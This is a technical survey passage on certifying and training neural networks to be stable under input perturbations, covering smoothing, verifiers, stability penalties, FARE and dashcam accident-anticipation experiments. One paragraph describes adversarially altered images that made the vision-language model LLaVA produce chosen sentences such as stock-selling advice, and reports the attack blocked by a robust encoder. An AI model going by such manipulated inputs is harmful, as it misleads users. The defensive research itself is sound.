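Outside of deliberate attacks, a designer may care more about how common harmful perturbations are than about whether one exists. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines the probabilistic robustness of an input as the probability that the predicted class stays the same under a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution within the radius. The same approach works for any of the stability limits if we count violations of the limit instead of class changes.

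Suppose we add random noise to one frame 3,000 times and the alarm decision never changes. If the true probability of a change is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.1%, so we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.1%.

DAD clips have 20 frames per second, or 72,000 per hour. If noise changed the decision in 0.1% of frames, 72 decisions would change every hour. Lowering the upper limit on the probability of a change to one in a million would take about three million runs without a single change, and the result would still apply only to the frame tested.

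Zhao lists more efficient methods for rare events, including multi-level splitting, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. Suppose 10% of random perturbations push the margin below a first level. The method then generates new perturbations around those, and 10% of the new ones push it below a second, lower level. If the margin reaches zero after six such rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the estimate takes thousands of runs instead of millions.

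No such estimate covers the worst case. In the earlier example with 4,096 features, random noise would change the decision only if its effect reached about 15 standard deviations. No feasible number of random draws would produce such an effect, although the worst perturbation of the same size as the noise easily changed the decision.

Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, show that robustness to random perturbations can differ greatly from robustness to adversarial attacks. For each CIFAR-10 image, they drew random perturbations until they could determine, using an exact binomial test, whether more or fewer than 1 in 10,000 caused an error. By their conservative estimate, 84.2% of images passed with an ordinary network and 82.9% with one trained on PGD attacks. Under a PGD attack, the two networks scored 1.25% and 47.07%, respectively.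 The ordinary network probably did better in the random test because it was more accurate on unperturbed images, at 94.4% against 84.4%.

The choice of distribution also matters. Independent noise in every pixel is easy to generate, but rain or glare changes many neighbouring pixels together. An upper limit of 0.1% for independent noise therefore does not apply to rain or glare.

### Certifying a decision by voting

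Randomized smoothing uses sampling to guarantee that a prediction stays the same under small changes to the input. It replaces the original classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common class. A small change to the input only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so it cannot change the result when the majority is clear.

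If the leading class has probability p₁ among the noisy copies and the runner-up has p₂, the winner stays the same for every input change with a Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, R is 0.68σ. The Rényi condition discussed earlier gave only 0.57σ at order 2.

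In practice we have to estimate the probabilities. Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier labels 950 of 1,000 noisy copies "accident". With 95% confidence, the true share is at least 93.7%, which gives a radius of about 0.15. If it labels all 1,000 copies "accident", the share is at least 99.7% and the radius is 0.27. This is the largest radius any classifier can get from 1,000 copies at this noise and confidence level, however robust it is.

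The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, which may still be fragile. A car would therefore have to use the vote, which would take 20,000 network runs per second at 20 frames per second and 1,000 copies per frame. The radius is also hard to use for inputs as large as CRASH's, where a change of 0.01 in every number has a Euclidean norm of 28.6, about a hundred times the certified radius of 0.27.

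### Certifying a vector

Latent features cannot be combined by voting because they are not classes. Center smoothing instead computes the feature vectors of many noisy copies of the input, finds the smallest ball that contains at least half of these vectors, and returns its centre as a typical value.

The guarantee holds because two balls in feature space must overlap. Suppose σ is 0.1 and we want to cover input changes of up to 0.1. We draw a ball around the clean centre that is large enough to hold more than 84% of the noisy copies' features. Suppose its radius is 0.12. By the same reasoning as for votes, this ball still holds more than half of the features after any permitted change. The smallest ball that holds at least half of the changed input's features therefore has a radius of at most 0.12. Since one ball holds more than half of these features and the other holds at least half, they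 must overlap, so their centres are at most 0.24 apart.

This directly bounds latent stability. As before, the bound applies to the smoothed features and holds only with a stated confidence, because we estimate the balls from samples. The certificate covers the prediction only if the layers that follow also use the smoothed features.

### Proving a limit by following the bounds

Bound propagation works on the original network and is deterministic. It starts with the range each input can take within the radius, then calculates a range for every value in the next layer, and so on up to the output. If the whole output range meets the limit, so does the output for every permitted perturbation.

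The calculated ranges are often too wide. Suppose two inputs are 0.53 and 0.50, and each can vary by up to 0.03 in either direction. One unit computes their difference, another their sum, and the output adds the two units. The second input cancels out, so the output is twice the first input and lies between 1.00 and 1.12. Calculating each unit's range separately and then adding the ranges gives 0.94 to 1.18, which is twice as wide, because this method doesn't account for both units depending on the same inputs. Over many layers, the excess width can grow until the result is useless.

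Current verifiers, the programs that search for such proofs, track these connections. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how the winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds each unit with linear functions, which would give the exact range in this example. If the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, such as a ReLU unit being on or off, and bounds each case separately. A verifier can end with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer. The competition awards ten points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

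The 2025 benchmarks included classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, as well as VGG-16, which has about 138 million parameters. CRASH uses the same type of network to encode its images. At least four of the seven ranked tools entered the VGG-16 benchmark, but they may not have been able to decide every instance. The parameter count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a larger radius leaves more units that could be either on or off, and each of these units can double the number of cases to check.

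Smoothing scales more easily because it only requires running the network. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to an image generator followed by ResNet-50, a classifier with about 25 million parameters, on a single 24 GB graphics card.

For SECURE, a verifier could skip VGG-16, since the perturbations apply to the features it outputs. The verifier would still have to propagate bounds through up to 100 recurrent steps, and the bounds may widen at each one. Softmax is less of an obstacle because the verifier can work with the logits. With two classes, keeping an accident probability within 0.05 of 0.62 is the same as keeping the logit gap between 0.28 and 0.71. The verifier could also check consistency over a whole region of inputs by treating the two networks as one network whose output is the difference between theirs.

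### What each metric misses

All these procedures need a measure of change, and the simplest is the flip rate, the share of perturbed inputs for which the predicted class changes. It relates directly to decisions but misses changes that don't alter the predicted class, such as a fall in accident probability from 0.95 to 0.55. With an alarm threshold of 0.8, that fall would turn the alarm off, so it is better to count how often the alarm state changes.

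Output divergence, such as mean squared error or Rényi divergence, measures how much the probabilities change. It captures the fall from 0.95 to 0.55 but does not show whether the change crossed the alarm threshold. As shown earlier, an average over frames can also hide a single large jump.

Raw latent distances depend on the scale of the features, so researchers often divide them by the length of the clean feature vector. However, this relative latent distance changes when a constant is added to every feature, even if the predictions stay the same. If the features are (0.8, 0.3), a shift of 0.1 is about 12% of their length. Adding 100 to both features and correcting for it in the next layer changes no prediction, but the same shift is now only 0.07% of the length. Dividing by the typical distance between the features of different clips avoids this problem because the added constant cancels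 out. Sabour and colleagues used a similar ratio when they divided the distance from the altered image to the guide by the distance from the source to the guide.

Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors and equals 1 when the directions are the same. If noise shrinks the features from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.08, 0.03), the cosine similarity is exactly 1, even though the logit gap in a layer that subtracts the second feature from the first would drop from 0.5 to 0.05. A large constant added to both features also brings the cosine similarity close to 1. The vectors (100.8, 100.3) and (100.3, 100.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.99999, yet the same layer would give them opposite decisions.

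A metric's name can be misleading. *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, a report from a testing tool by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, lists a "prediction stability" of 0.85 for a CIFAR-10 classifier on the images it classified correctly. This figure is the average difference between the two highest class probabilities. The tool calculates it without perturbing anything, so it measures the network's confidence, which can be high even when the network is fragile.

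### Three kinds of evidence on the same classifiers

Zhang and colleagues used sampling, certificates and attacks to compare a standard ResNet-50 image classifier with a concept bottleneck model built on the same network. They varied the images through a generator, which turns a vector of numbers (its latent code) into a picture, rather than by perturbing pixels. They either added noise to the latent code or flipped concepts inside the generator, such as a bird's colour. The "latent space" in their results is therefore the generator's, and a certified radius there limits changes to the latent code, not to the classifier's own features.

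The table shows results for pictures of birds. The attack figures are for the larger of the two attack sizes they tested.

| Measurement | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, weakest random noise on the code | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Flip rate, five random concept flips | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Average certified radius in the code, σ = 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| Accuracy under attack on the code | 8% | 23.5% |
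| Accuracy under attack on the concepts | 44% | 41% |

The standard classifier looks slightly better in the random tests, although only one of the flip-rate differences, the one for five concept flips, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also has the larger certified radius. However, the concept bottleneck was almost three times as accurate when the code was attacked. Someone who used only one of these methods could therefore have chosen either model, depending on the method.

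The study also tested latent stability by measuring how far the bottleneck model's internal concept scores moved. This distance tracked the flip rate better than the number of changed concepts did. Flipping five concepts moved the scores by 3.61 on average and changed 80.1% of the model's predictions. One level of noise on the code changed only about three concepts but moved the scores by 4.08 and changed 87.8% of the predictions.

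On a second data set, RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes, both classifiers had an average certified radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.1. Both had reached the maximum, because the radius cannot exceed about 0.25 with 1,000 noisy copies and the strict confidence settings used. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the result to the clear separation between the classes. Determining whether one classifier is more robust would require more copies.

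Average radii can also mislead because they leave out inputs on which the vote is wrong or too close to call. In a further test on birds, Zhang and colleagues raised the probability of flipping each concept from 5% to 30%. The share of pictures that the standard classifier's vote classified correctly fell from 100% to 12.5%, and the share with a guarantee against even one flip stayed below 2%. The classifier's average certified radius nevertheless rose from 0.01 to 0.22 concept flips.

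"Correct" in this study means agreement with the label that both classifiers gave the unperturbed picture, so the figures measure stability rather than accuracy. All the pictures came from generators, so results on real photographs could differ.

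## How are networks trained to be consistent and stable?

Most methods add penalties to the task loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the true labels. Each penalty measures how strongly the network violates one property. For example, a penalty can be the squared distance between the network's features on a clean input and on a perturbed one. Training minimises the task loss plus each penalty multiplied by a fixed weight.

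The stability penalties depend on the perturbation, so training alternates between two searches:

1. With the network's parameters held fixed, an inner search looks for a perturbation within the radius that makes the penalties large, usually with PGD.
2. With that perturbation held fixed, an outer step changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss.

The inner search has to start again for each training batch, because a perturbation that was harmful under the old parameters may be harmless under the new ones.

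### The five terms of SECURE's loss

Wang and colleagues train their copy of CRASH on ten clips at a time. The loss has five terms.

| Term | What it compares | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | The new network's predictions and the true labels | CRASH's own formula |
| Prediction consistency | The two networks' outputs on clean input | 50 |
| Prediction stability | The new network's outputs on clean and perturbed input | 50 |
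| Latent consistency | The two networks' hidden states on clean input | 0.01 |
| Latent stability | The new network's hidden states on clean and perturbed input | 0.01 |

The main part of the task loss is a sum over the frames of each clip. In a harmless clip, each frame adds the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of "no accident". In an accident clip, each frame adds the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of "accident", multiplied by a weight that makes early frames count less. The weight is 1 at the moment of the accident, 0.37 two seconds before it and 0.14 four seconds before it. A second part of the loss trains an auxiliary prediction for the whole clip, which the network computes from all the hidden states.

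A weight of 50 can constrain predictions only weakly, depending on how the distances are averaged. The task loss sums over the frames of a clip, whereas mean squared error, if it covers the whole clip, divides by the number of frames. With 100 frames, a weight of 50 then amounts to only 0.5 per frame. Suppose the reference model, CRASH, gives an accident clip a probability of 0.10 throughout, and the task loss has no further multiplier. At the moment of the accident, the sum of the task loss and the consistency penalty is lowest at a probability of 1, the same as without the penalty. Four seconds earlier, it is lowest at 0.42. If the penalty applied to each frame separately, a weight of 50 would hold the probability at the accident down to 0.16, as calculated in an earlier section.

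The latent penalties are small by comparison. The mean squared error between two hidden states cannot exceed 4, so each latent penalty adds at most 0.04 to the loss. A gap of 0.028 between two accident probabilities also adds 0.04. It is therefore surprising that adding latent stability to the loss gives the largest gain in the ablation, which the next section examines.

### How SECURE searches for a perturbation

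Wang and colleagues use a radius of 0.01, a step size of 0.002 and 20 steps. At each step, their printed formula takes the gradient of the four penalties with respect to the perturbation, averages it over the batch, multiplies it by the step size and adds the result to the perturbation. The usual projection then keeps the perturbation within the radius. Several details of this formula would weaken the search if the code followed it literally.

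First, the formula uses a single perturbation for the whole batch, whereas the definition of stability allows a different worst perturbation for each input. Suppose the output for one clip changes by the sum of two feature shifts, and the output for another changes by their difference. If each shift can be at most 0.01, a separate perturbation for each clip can change both outputs by 0.02. A shared perturbation that changes one output by 0.02 leaves the other unchanged, so the average squared change is 0.0002 instead of 0.0004. With ten clips, the reduction could be larger.

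Only the two stability penalties can guide the search for the perturbation. The two consistency penalties compare the networks on clean input, so they do not depend on the perturbation and their gradients with respect to it are zero.

If the searches for the stability penalties start at zero perturbation, they stay there for all 20 steps because, as the previous section explained, the squared distance between clean and perturbed outputs has zero gradient at that point. The stability penalties would then be zero, and the network would train only on the labels and the consistency penalties. A random starting point solves this, but the paper does not mention one. Adding the stability penalties to the loss does change the ablation results, which suggests that the code starts from a nonzero perturbation.

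Step length also matters. Standard PGD takes sign-based steps of fixed length, but the printed formula uses the gradient itself, which is small when the perturbation has had little effect. For the two-feature network from earlier sections, with input (0.53, 0.50) and a starting perturbation of (0.001, −0.001), sign-based steps reach the limit of 0.01 after five. If each clip has its own perturbation, averaging over ten clips divides each perturbation's gradient by ten, and the printed formula reaches only about 0.0014 after all 20 steps. Steeper gradients would produce longer steps, so the strength of the search depends on the network under attack.

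Finally, the search adds the output and latent penalties without their weights. Suppose one perturbation causes an output error of 0.01 and a latent error of 0.05, while another causes 0.002 and 0.10. The search selects the second because its sum is larger. But with weights of 50 for the output error and 0.01 for the latent error, the first adds about 0.50 to the training loss and the second about 0.10. The search can therefore concentrate on changes in the hidden state that contribute little to the loss used in the outer step.

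The code may well differ from the formula. Many PGD programs store a separate perturbation for each example, initialize it randomly and update it with sign steps, and a paper can easily omit such details. The paper does not link to code that would settle these points, so anyone reproducing SECURE has to decide each one.

### Stability training with random noise

The idea of a separate stability penalty is about ten years older than SECURE. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) wanted image classifiers to cope with compression, resizing and cropping. In one of their examples, the network gave "fox" a score of 27% in one video frame and 63% in a neighbouring one, although the two frames look identical to a person.

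Stability training makes a copy of each image with Gaussian noise in every pixel and penalises the distance between the network's outputs for the two images. The task loss applies only to the clean image, because Zheng and colleagues found that training on the labels of noisy copies made the network worse at its original task. In a test of ranking images by similarity, adding noisy copies to the training data reduced the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with twice as much noise. A network trained with the stability penalty scored 7,368.

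They also applied the method to Inception, a large image classifier of the time, and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. In the table, a lower JPEG quality level means stronger compression.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

Zheng and colleagues saved computation by first training the network normally and then applying the penalty only to the final layers. The features from the earlier layers therefore did not change, and the gain came from how the final layers used them. In their experiments, this worked as well as applying the penalty to the whole network from the start.

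The text describes the penalty for classifiers as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs agree, but the printed formula is a cross-entropy, which can be positive even then. If the network gives an accident probability of 0.62 with and without noise, the cross-entropy is 0.66. If it gives 0.90 both times, the cross-entropy is 0.33. Training can thus lower the penalty by making the network more confident, even when noise doesn't change its output.

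Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, compared stability training with data augmentation, which trains the network on distorted images and their labels. Stability training did as well or better on specific distortions, helped against a wider range of distortions that were absent from training, and was less sensitive to the choice of settings.

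Training with random noise takes little compute because it doesn't require searching for the worst perturbation, but it offers little protection against worst-case attacks. Adversarial logit pairing, described in the previous section, replaced the random noise with attacks. TRADES, covered in a later section, also penalises differences between the outputs on clean and attacked images.

### ARREST: keeping the features of an accurate network

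Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff*, added a frozen reference model. Their method, ARREST, first trains a network on clean images, freezes one copy and trains the other further on attacked images. Its loss has two terms:

- the task loss on the attacked image
- 50 times the distance between the new network's features on the attacked image and the frozen network's features on the clean image.

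The second term combines consistency and stability, which SECURE penalises separately. The reference model therefore also shows where the perturbed features should end up.

The distance in ARREST depends on the angle between the two feature vectors, not their lengths. As the previous section showed, such a measure does not detect when the features shrink uniformly and the margin shrinks with them. ARREST has some protection against this because it also trains the network to classify the attacked image correctly. But its inner search maximises only the task loss, so it finds perturbations that cause wrong answers. Training may never include perturbations that move the features further without changing the answer.

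ARREST also has a safeguard called noisy replay. During the first half of the additional training, it measures the angle between the new network's features and the reference model's on each clean image. If the angle exceeds a limit (30 degrees in the main experiment), the network trains on a randomly perturbed image instead of an attacked one. Suzuki and colleagues also tried using clean images in place of the randomly perturbed ones, but robustness then did not improve during training.

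The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for a WideResNet-34-10, a common network in robustness research. The attacks could change each colour value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.37% | 0% |
| Attacked images from the start | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Clean images, then attacked images | 87.54% | 48.74% |
| The same with the feature penalty | 88.52% | 50.20% |
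| The same with noisy replay | 88.94% | 48.63% |
| ARREST, with both | 90.24% | 50.20% |

Much of the gain in robustness came from starting with an already trained network. The feature penalty further improved both clean and robust accuracy, while noisy replay mainly helped clean accuracy. When Suzuki and colleagues had the new network copy the reference model's logits instead of its features, both clean accuracy (87.45%) and robust accuracy (49.62%) were lower. This is some of the best direct evidence for including a latent property, although it comes from one network and one data set.

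Latent consistency can be measured by the cosine similarity between a network's features and the reference model's. On clean test images, this similarity averaged 0.901 for ARREST, 0.753 for the additional training without safeguards and 0.255 for a network trained on attacks from the start. The last figure is hard to interpret because two separately trained networks can store the same information in a different order, which lowers the similarity without making either network worse.

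### When the stability penalty pulls the wrong way

Training can reduce a stability penalty by moving the perturbed features towards the clean ones, or the clean features towards the perturbed ones. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) argues that the second change damages features that were useful for classification.

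They tested this by comparing gradients. Two losses conflict on a parameter if raising it would reduce one loss and lowering it would reduce the other. With a plain stability penalty, the penalty and the task loss conflicted on more than 40% of the parameters. The conflict was strong when the penalty could change only the clean features, but most of it disappeared when the penalty could change only the perturbed features.

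The paper's method, AR-AT, therefore treats the clean features as constants when it computes the gradient of the penalty, a technique called stop-gradient. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a small network, stop-gradient alone slightly reduced both clean and robust accuracy. The second problem was batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using their average and spread over a batch. Clean and attacked images have different averages, so statistics from a mixture suit neither. AR-AT uses separate normalisation layers for the two during training. Together, the two changes raised clean accuracy from 82.93% to 85.51% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.50% to 49.30%.

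The complete method also includes, among other parts, a small network that predicts the clean features from the perturbed ones. On the larger WideResNet, it reached 90.89% clean and 50.77% robust accuracy, slightly above ARREST on both. Averaging the parameters during training lowered clean accuracy to 90.06% and raised robust accuracy to 54.03%. The comparison with ARREST is not perfectly controlled, because Waseda and colleagues took ARREST's figures from its original paper.

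Their analysis also suggests why ARREST works. A frozen reference model cannot move towards the perturbed features, so it has the same effect as stop-gradient, and it keeps its own normalisation statistics. But copying a reference does not guarantee stability within the new network. In their ResNet-18 test, LBGAT, which copies a separate network's outputs, had higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES, but its clean and attacked features were less similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.924 against 0.969. The plain stability penalty gave the highest similarity, 0.9985, but its features separated the classes poorly.

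SECURE's stability penalties, as printed, can move the clean output as well as the perturbed one. If the clean output is 0.60 and the perturbed output is 0.41, the penalty pushes both towards the middle. The consistency penalty pushes the clean output back towards the reference model's output, which may prevent most of the damage. Wang and colleagues do not report whether the gradients of these penalties conflict. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) finds such a conflict between the task losses on clean and attacked images, and concludes that a fixed weighted average of the two losses misses the best available compromise.

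### FARE: training without labels

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) introduces FARE, which, unlike ARREST, doesn't need labels. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which map images and texts into the same feature space. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's features with those of texts such as "A photo of a dog" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity. It can do this for classes it was never specifically trained to distinguish, which is called zero-shot classification.

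Other systems also use CLIP's image features. LLaVA, for example, passes them to a language model that answers questions about the picture. Changing the features would normally mean retraining these systems, so FARE keeps them close to the original. For an image x, its loss is

max ‖h(x + δ) − h₀(x)‖² over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where h is the new image encoder, h₀ the frozen original, and the radius uses the maximum norm.

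Limiting this distance limits both latent properties. Suppose the unsquared distance is at most d for every permitted perturbation. A perturbation of zero is permitted, so the new encoder's clean features are within d of the original encoder's, which is latent consistency. The new encoder's clean and perturbed features are both within d of the same point, so by the triangle inequality they are at most 2d apart, which is latent stability. Like SECURE, FARE needs a random start at first, because the new encoder begins as an exact copy and the distance at the clean image is zero. Once the two encoders differ, the random start is usually no longer needed.

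Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small changes in the features have a limited effect on the cosine similarities used for classification. If the original feature vector has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, its cosine similarity with any text changes by at most 0.1. A change of that size could still alter the predicted class if two classes have nearly the same similarity.

The training made two passes over ImageNet's images, with ten PGD steps per image, and took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally. The comparison method, TeCoA, trains the encoder on attacked images with ImageNet's labels. The table shows average accuracy over 13 other data sets.

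| Image encoder | Clean | Attacks up to 2/255 | Attacks up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

On clean images, FARE's average accuracy is about seven points higher than TeCoA's. Its robustness is similar, and lower in one case. On ImageNet, TeCoA was better on both clean and attacked images because its training used ImageNet labels. Results also varied widely between data sets. On EuroSAT, a satellite image data set, the milder version of FARE reduced clean accuracy from 62.6% to 25.4%. Training kept the features close on ImageNet photographs, but this evidently did not carry over to satellite images. An accident network could have the same problem with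 night-time or snow scenes that are missing from its training data.

Replacing LLaVA's image encoder with a FARE encoder blocked the targeted attacks tested, without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, such as advice to sell one's stocks, by altering 25 pictures for each. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder, but none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, even when the attack ran for 10,000 steps.

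### From a penalty to a limit

FARE has no separate control for consistency on clean images. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) found that FARE's clean accuracy dropped sharply early in training, especially at radii of 8/255 and 10/255. Adding a consistency penalty with a fixed weight helped, but it considerably reduced robustness.

LORE replaces the fixed weight with a limit on how far a clean image's features may move from the original ones. The squared distance between the new and original features may be at most a share ρ of the original features' squared length. A small additional network assigns each image its own penalty weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. If ρ is 0.10, training raises the weight for an image whose squared distance is 15% of the squared length and lowers it for an image at 5%. The lower weight gives the encoder more freedom to become robust on that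 image. In Khodabandeh and colleagues' experiments, LORE had higher robust accuracy than the fixed penalty at similar or better clean accuracy.

This is closer to the SECURE definition than SECURE's own training, which only minimises an average. LORE gives more weight to exactly the inputs that exceed the limit. It still doesn't guarantee that every image complies, because the additional network only approximates the right weights and training can end while some images exceed the limit.

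The limit also has to be small to constrain decisions much. Khodabandeh and colleagues show that the cosine similarity with any text can change by at most 2√ρ. For ρ = 0.10 this is 0.63, which would allow almost any change of class. Keeping the change within 0.1 would require a ρ of 0.0025.

Other work extends FARE's approach or examines its side effects. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes CLIP's text encoder robust as well. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder with FARE's loss and another with TeCoA's, and uses both to guide a third. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that robust training makes CLIP's encoder much less sensitive to fine differences between pixels. The training is meant to do this, but it also leaves less of that sensitivity for defences that rely on it.

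One such defence adds random noise to a picture and measures how far its features move. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), strong noise moves the features of attacked pictures much further than those of clean ones in the original CLIP. Weak noise has the opposite effect, so an attacked picture can look slightly more stable than a clean one. In FARE's encoder, noise moves the features of clean and attacked pictures by almost the same amount, so the difference that could have revealed an attack largely disappears.

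### Shaping whole classes

The methods described so far compare individual inputs. In *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection*, Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues (2024) consider this too restrictive and compare classes instead. Their training moves each class's cluster of noisy features towards its cluster of clean features. A second loss makes each clean cluster more compact and moves it away from the decision boundaries.

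Matching clusters is a weaker condition than latent stability. Suppose two accident clips have features (1, 0) and (3, 0), and noise swaps them. The clean and noisy clusters are identical, yet each clip's features have moved by 2. Features that stay within a compact cluster cannot move far. This may be enough for a classifier that only has to predict the class, but in CRASH, replacing one accident scene's features with another's could cause errors in later frames.

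Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with only Gaussian noise and report that the networks also performed better on partly covered and low-resolution images, including pictures of roads. They prove that training with noise reduces the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes around an input. Low curvature in turn makes the features more stable under Gaussian noise.

*Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) reserves a block of features for each class. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five features and 12 are left over. Training penalizes all activity outside the correct class's block, so the 12 leftover features should stay near zero for every image. An accident-detection network with 512 features and two classes would reserve 256 for each class.

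The paper's robustness guarantee, like the formula in the section on decisions, divides a score by the distance between two weight vectors. It covers shifts in the features but does not limit how far a change in the image can move them. This matters because, on ImageNet-100, CCAR was more accurate than ordinary training under Gaussian noise and a single-step attack, but only about as accurate under 20-step PGD. Alqithami's compact clusters, discussed earlier, also failed against strong attacks.

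Adversarial training makes the decision boundary more complicated. *Robust Alignment* (2026) argues that accuracy falls because features near this boundary no longer match what the images contain. Its training target is therefore to restore this match rather than to keep features fixed however the input changes. This addresses the conflict between stability and truth more directly than a plain penalty does.

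### Denoising the input instead of retraining

Denoised diffusion smoothing processes the input without changing the classifier's parameters. It builds on randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. An ordinary classifier usually does badly on noisy images, so the vote is often wrong or too close to certify anything. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solved this by denoising each copy before classifying it.

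They used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. The procedure for one copy is short:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion model's noise setting that matches σ, and rescale the image accordingly.
3. Let the diffusion model estimate the clean image in a single step.
4. Classify the estimate with the unchanged classifier.

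The second step is necessary because diffusion models shrink the image as they add noise. They multiply the image by √a and add noise with variance 1 − a, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise increases. The two noise levels match, relative to the image, when σ² = (1 − a)/a. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8, so the noisy image must be multiplied by √a, or about 0.89.

Image generators normally remove noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that removing it in a single step was faster and gave better classification. They argue that the noisy image already contains all the available information about the original, and that further steps invent plausible details that can mislead the classifier.

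On ImageNet, the method certified 71.1% of test images as correctly classified under any change with a Euclidean norm of up to 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needed further training. But this radius is small. An ImageNet picture here has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by a third of one brightness level out of 255 gives a norm of 0.5. At a radius of 3, the method certified only 13.1%, against 23.4% for the best network trained specifically for smoothing. Strong noise removes so much of the image that the diffusion model has too little information to reconstruct the rest reliably.

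Of the four properties, the vote provides a stable decision with a certificate. Consistency depends on the diffusion model. If it restored every image perfectly, the classifier would receive the original input and always give the reference model's answer. Any detail it loses or adds can cause a disagreement with the reference model. The certificate does not guarantee latent stability, because it covers the winning class and not the features behind each vote.

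Hu and colleagues adapted the method to their medical concept network, where it has to stabilise a list of concepts as well as a diagnosis. Their theorem gives the minimum noise needed for each. The minimum for the diagnosis follows from the Rényi condition discussed earlier, while the minimum for the concepts depends on how close the scores near the cut-off are.

Hu and colleagues say in one place that they add the noise to the numerical representations of the image patches, and in another that they add it to the image itself. A ready-made diffusion model can clean images, but patch representations would need their own denoiser. The guarantee also depends on this choice, because it covers only perturbations of whatever receives the noise. The printed algorithm returns the concepts from one noisy copy, so its result is random and two runs on the same scan could list different concepts. Hu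 and colleagues mention repeating the process several times, but a certificate needs many copies.

*Beyond Classification* (2025) tests diffusion smoothing on tasks other than classification. For accident anticipation, adding the noise to the video frames would have an advantage over SECURE's training, because the certificate would cover changes to the camera image and not just to CRASH's features. But the diffusion model would have to preserve small, distant road users, and cleaning each frame separately could itself make the accident probability flicker from frame to frame. The next section covers how much computation the many additional network runs require.

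## What have experiments in driving and medicine shown?

Wang and colleagues compared SECURE with CRASH, the network it started from, on two dashcam data sets, DAD and the Car Crash Dataset (CCD). DAD is the harder of the two. CCD has 1,500 five-second clips that contain an accident and 3,000 that do not, and most recent networks separate the two groups almost perfectly.

### SECURE under two kinds of noise

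The tests used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.2. Input noise changes the features that CRASH computes from each frame. Weight noise changes the parameters of the second GRU layer, which produces the latent representation. Each cell shows the average precision (AP), then the mean warning time (mTTA).

| Noise | CRASH on DAD | SECURE on DAD | CRASH on CCD | SECURE on CCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
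| None | 67.21%, 3.02 s | 68.67%, 3.13 s | 99.53%, 4.55 s | 99.73%, 4.58 s |
| Input, 0.1 | 65.83%, 3.05 s | 68.42%, 3.12 s | 99.29%, 4.54 s | 99.67%, 4.48 s |
| Input, 0.2 | 63.37%, 2.96 s | 68.32%, 3.06 s | 99.17%, 3.97 s | 99.48%, 4.48 s |
| Weights, 0.1 | 64.41%, 2.98 s | 68.19%, 3.08 s | 98.88%, 3.07 s | 99.29%, 3.19 s |
| Weights, 0.2 | 44.73%, 3.12 s | 57.61%, 3.21 s | 69.26%, 3.41 s | 81.45%, 3.43 s |

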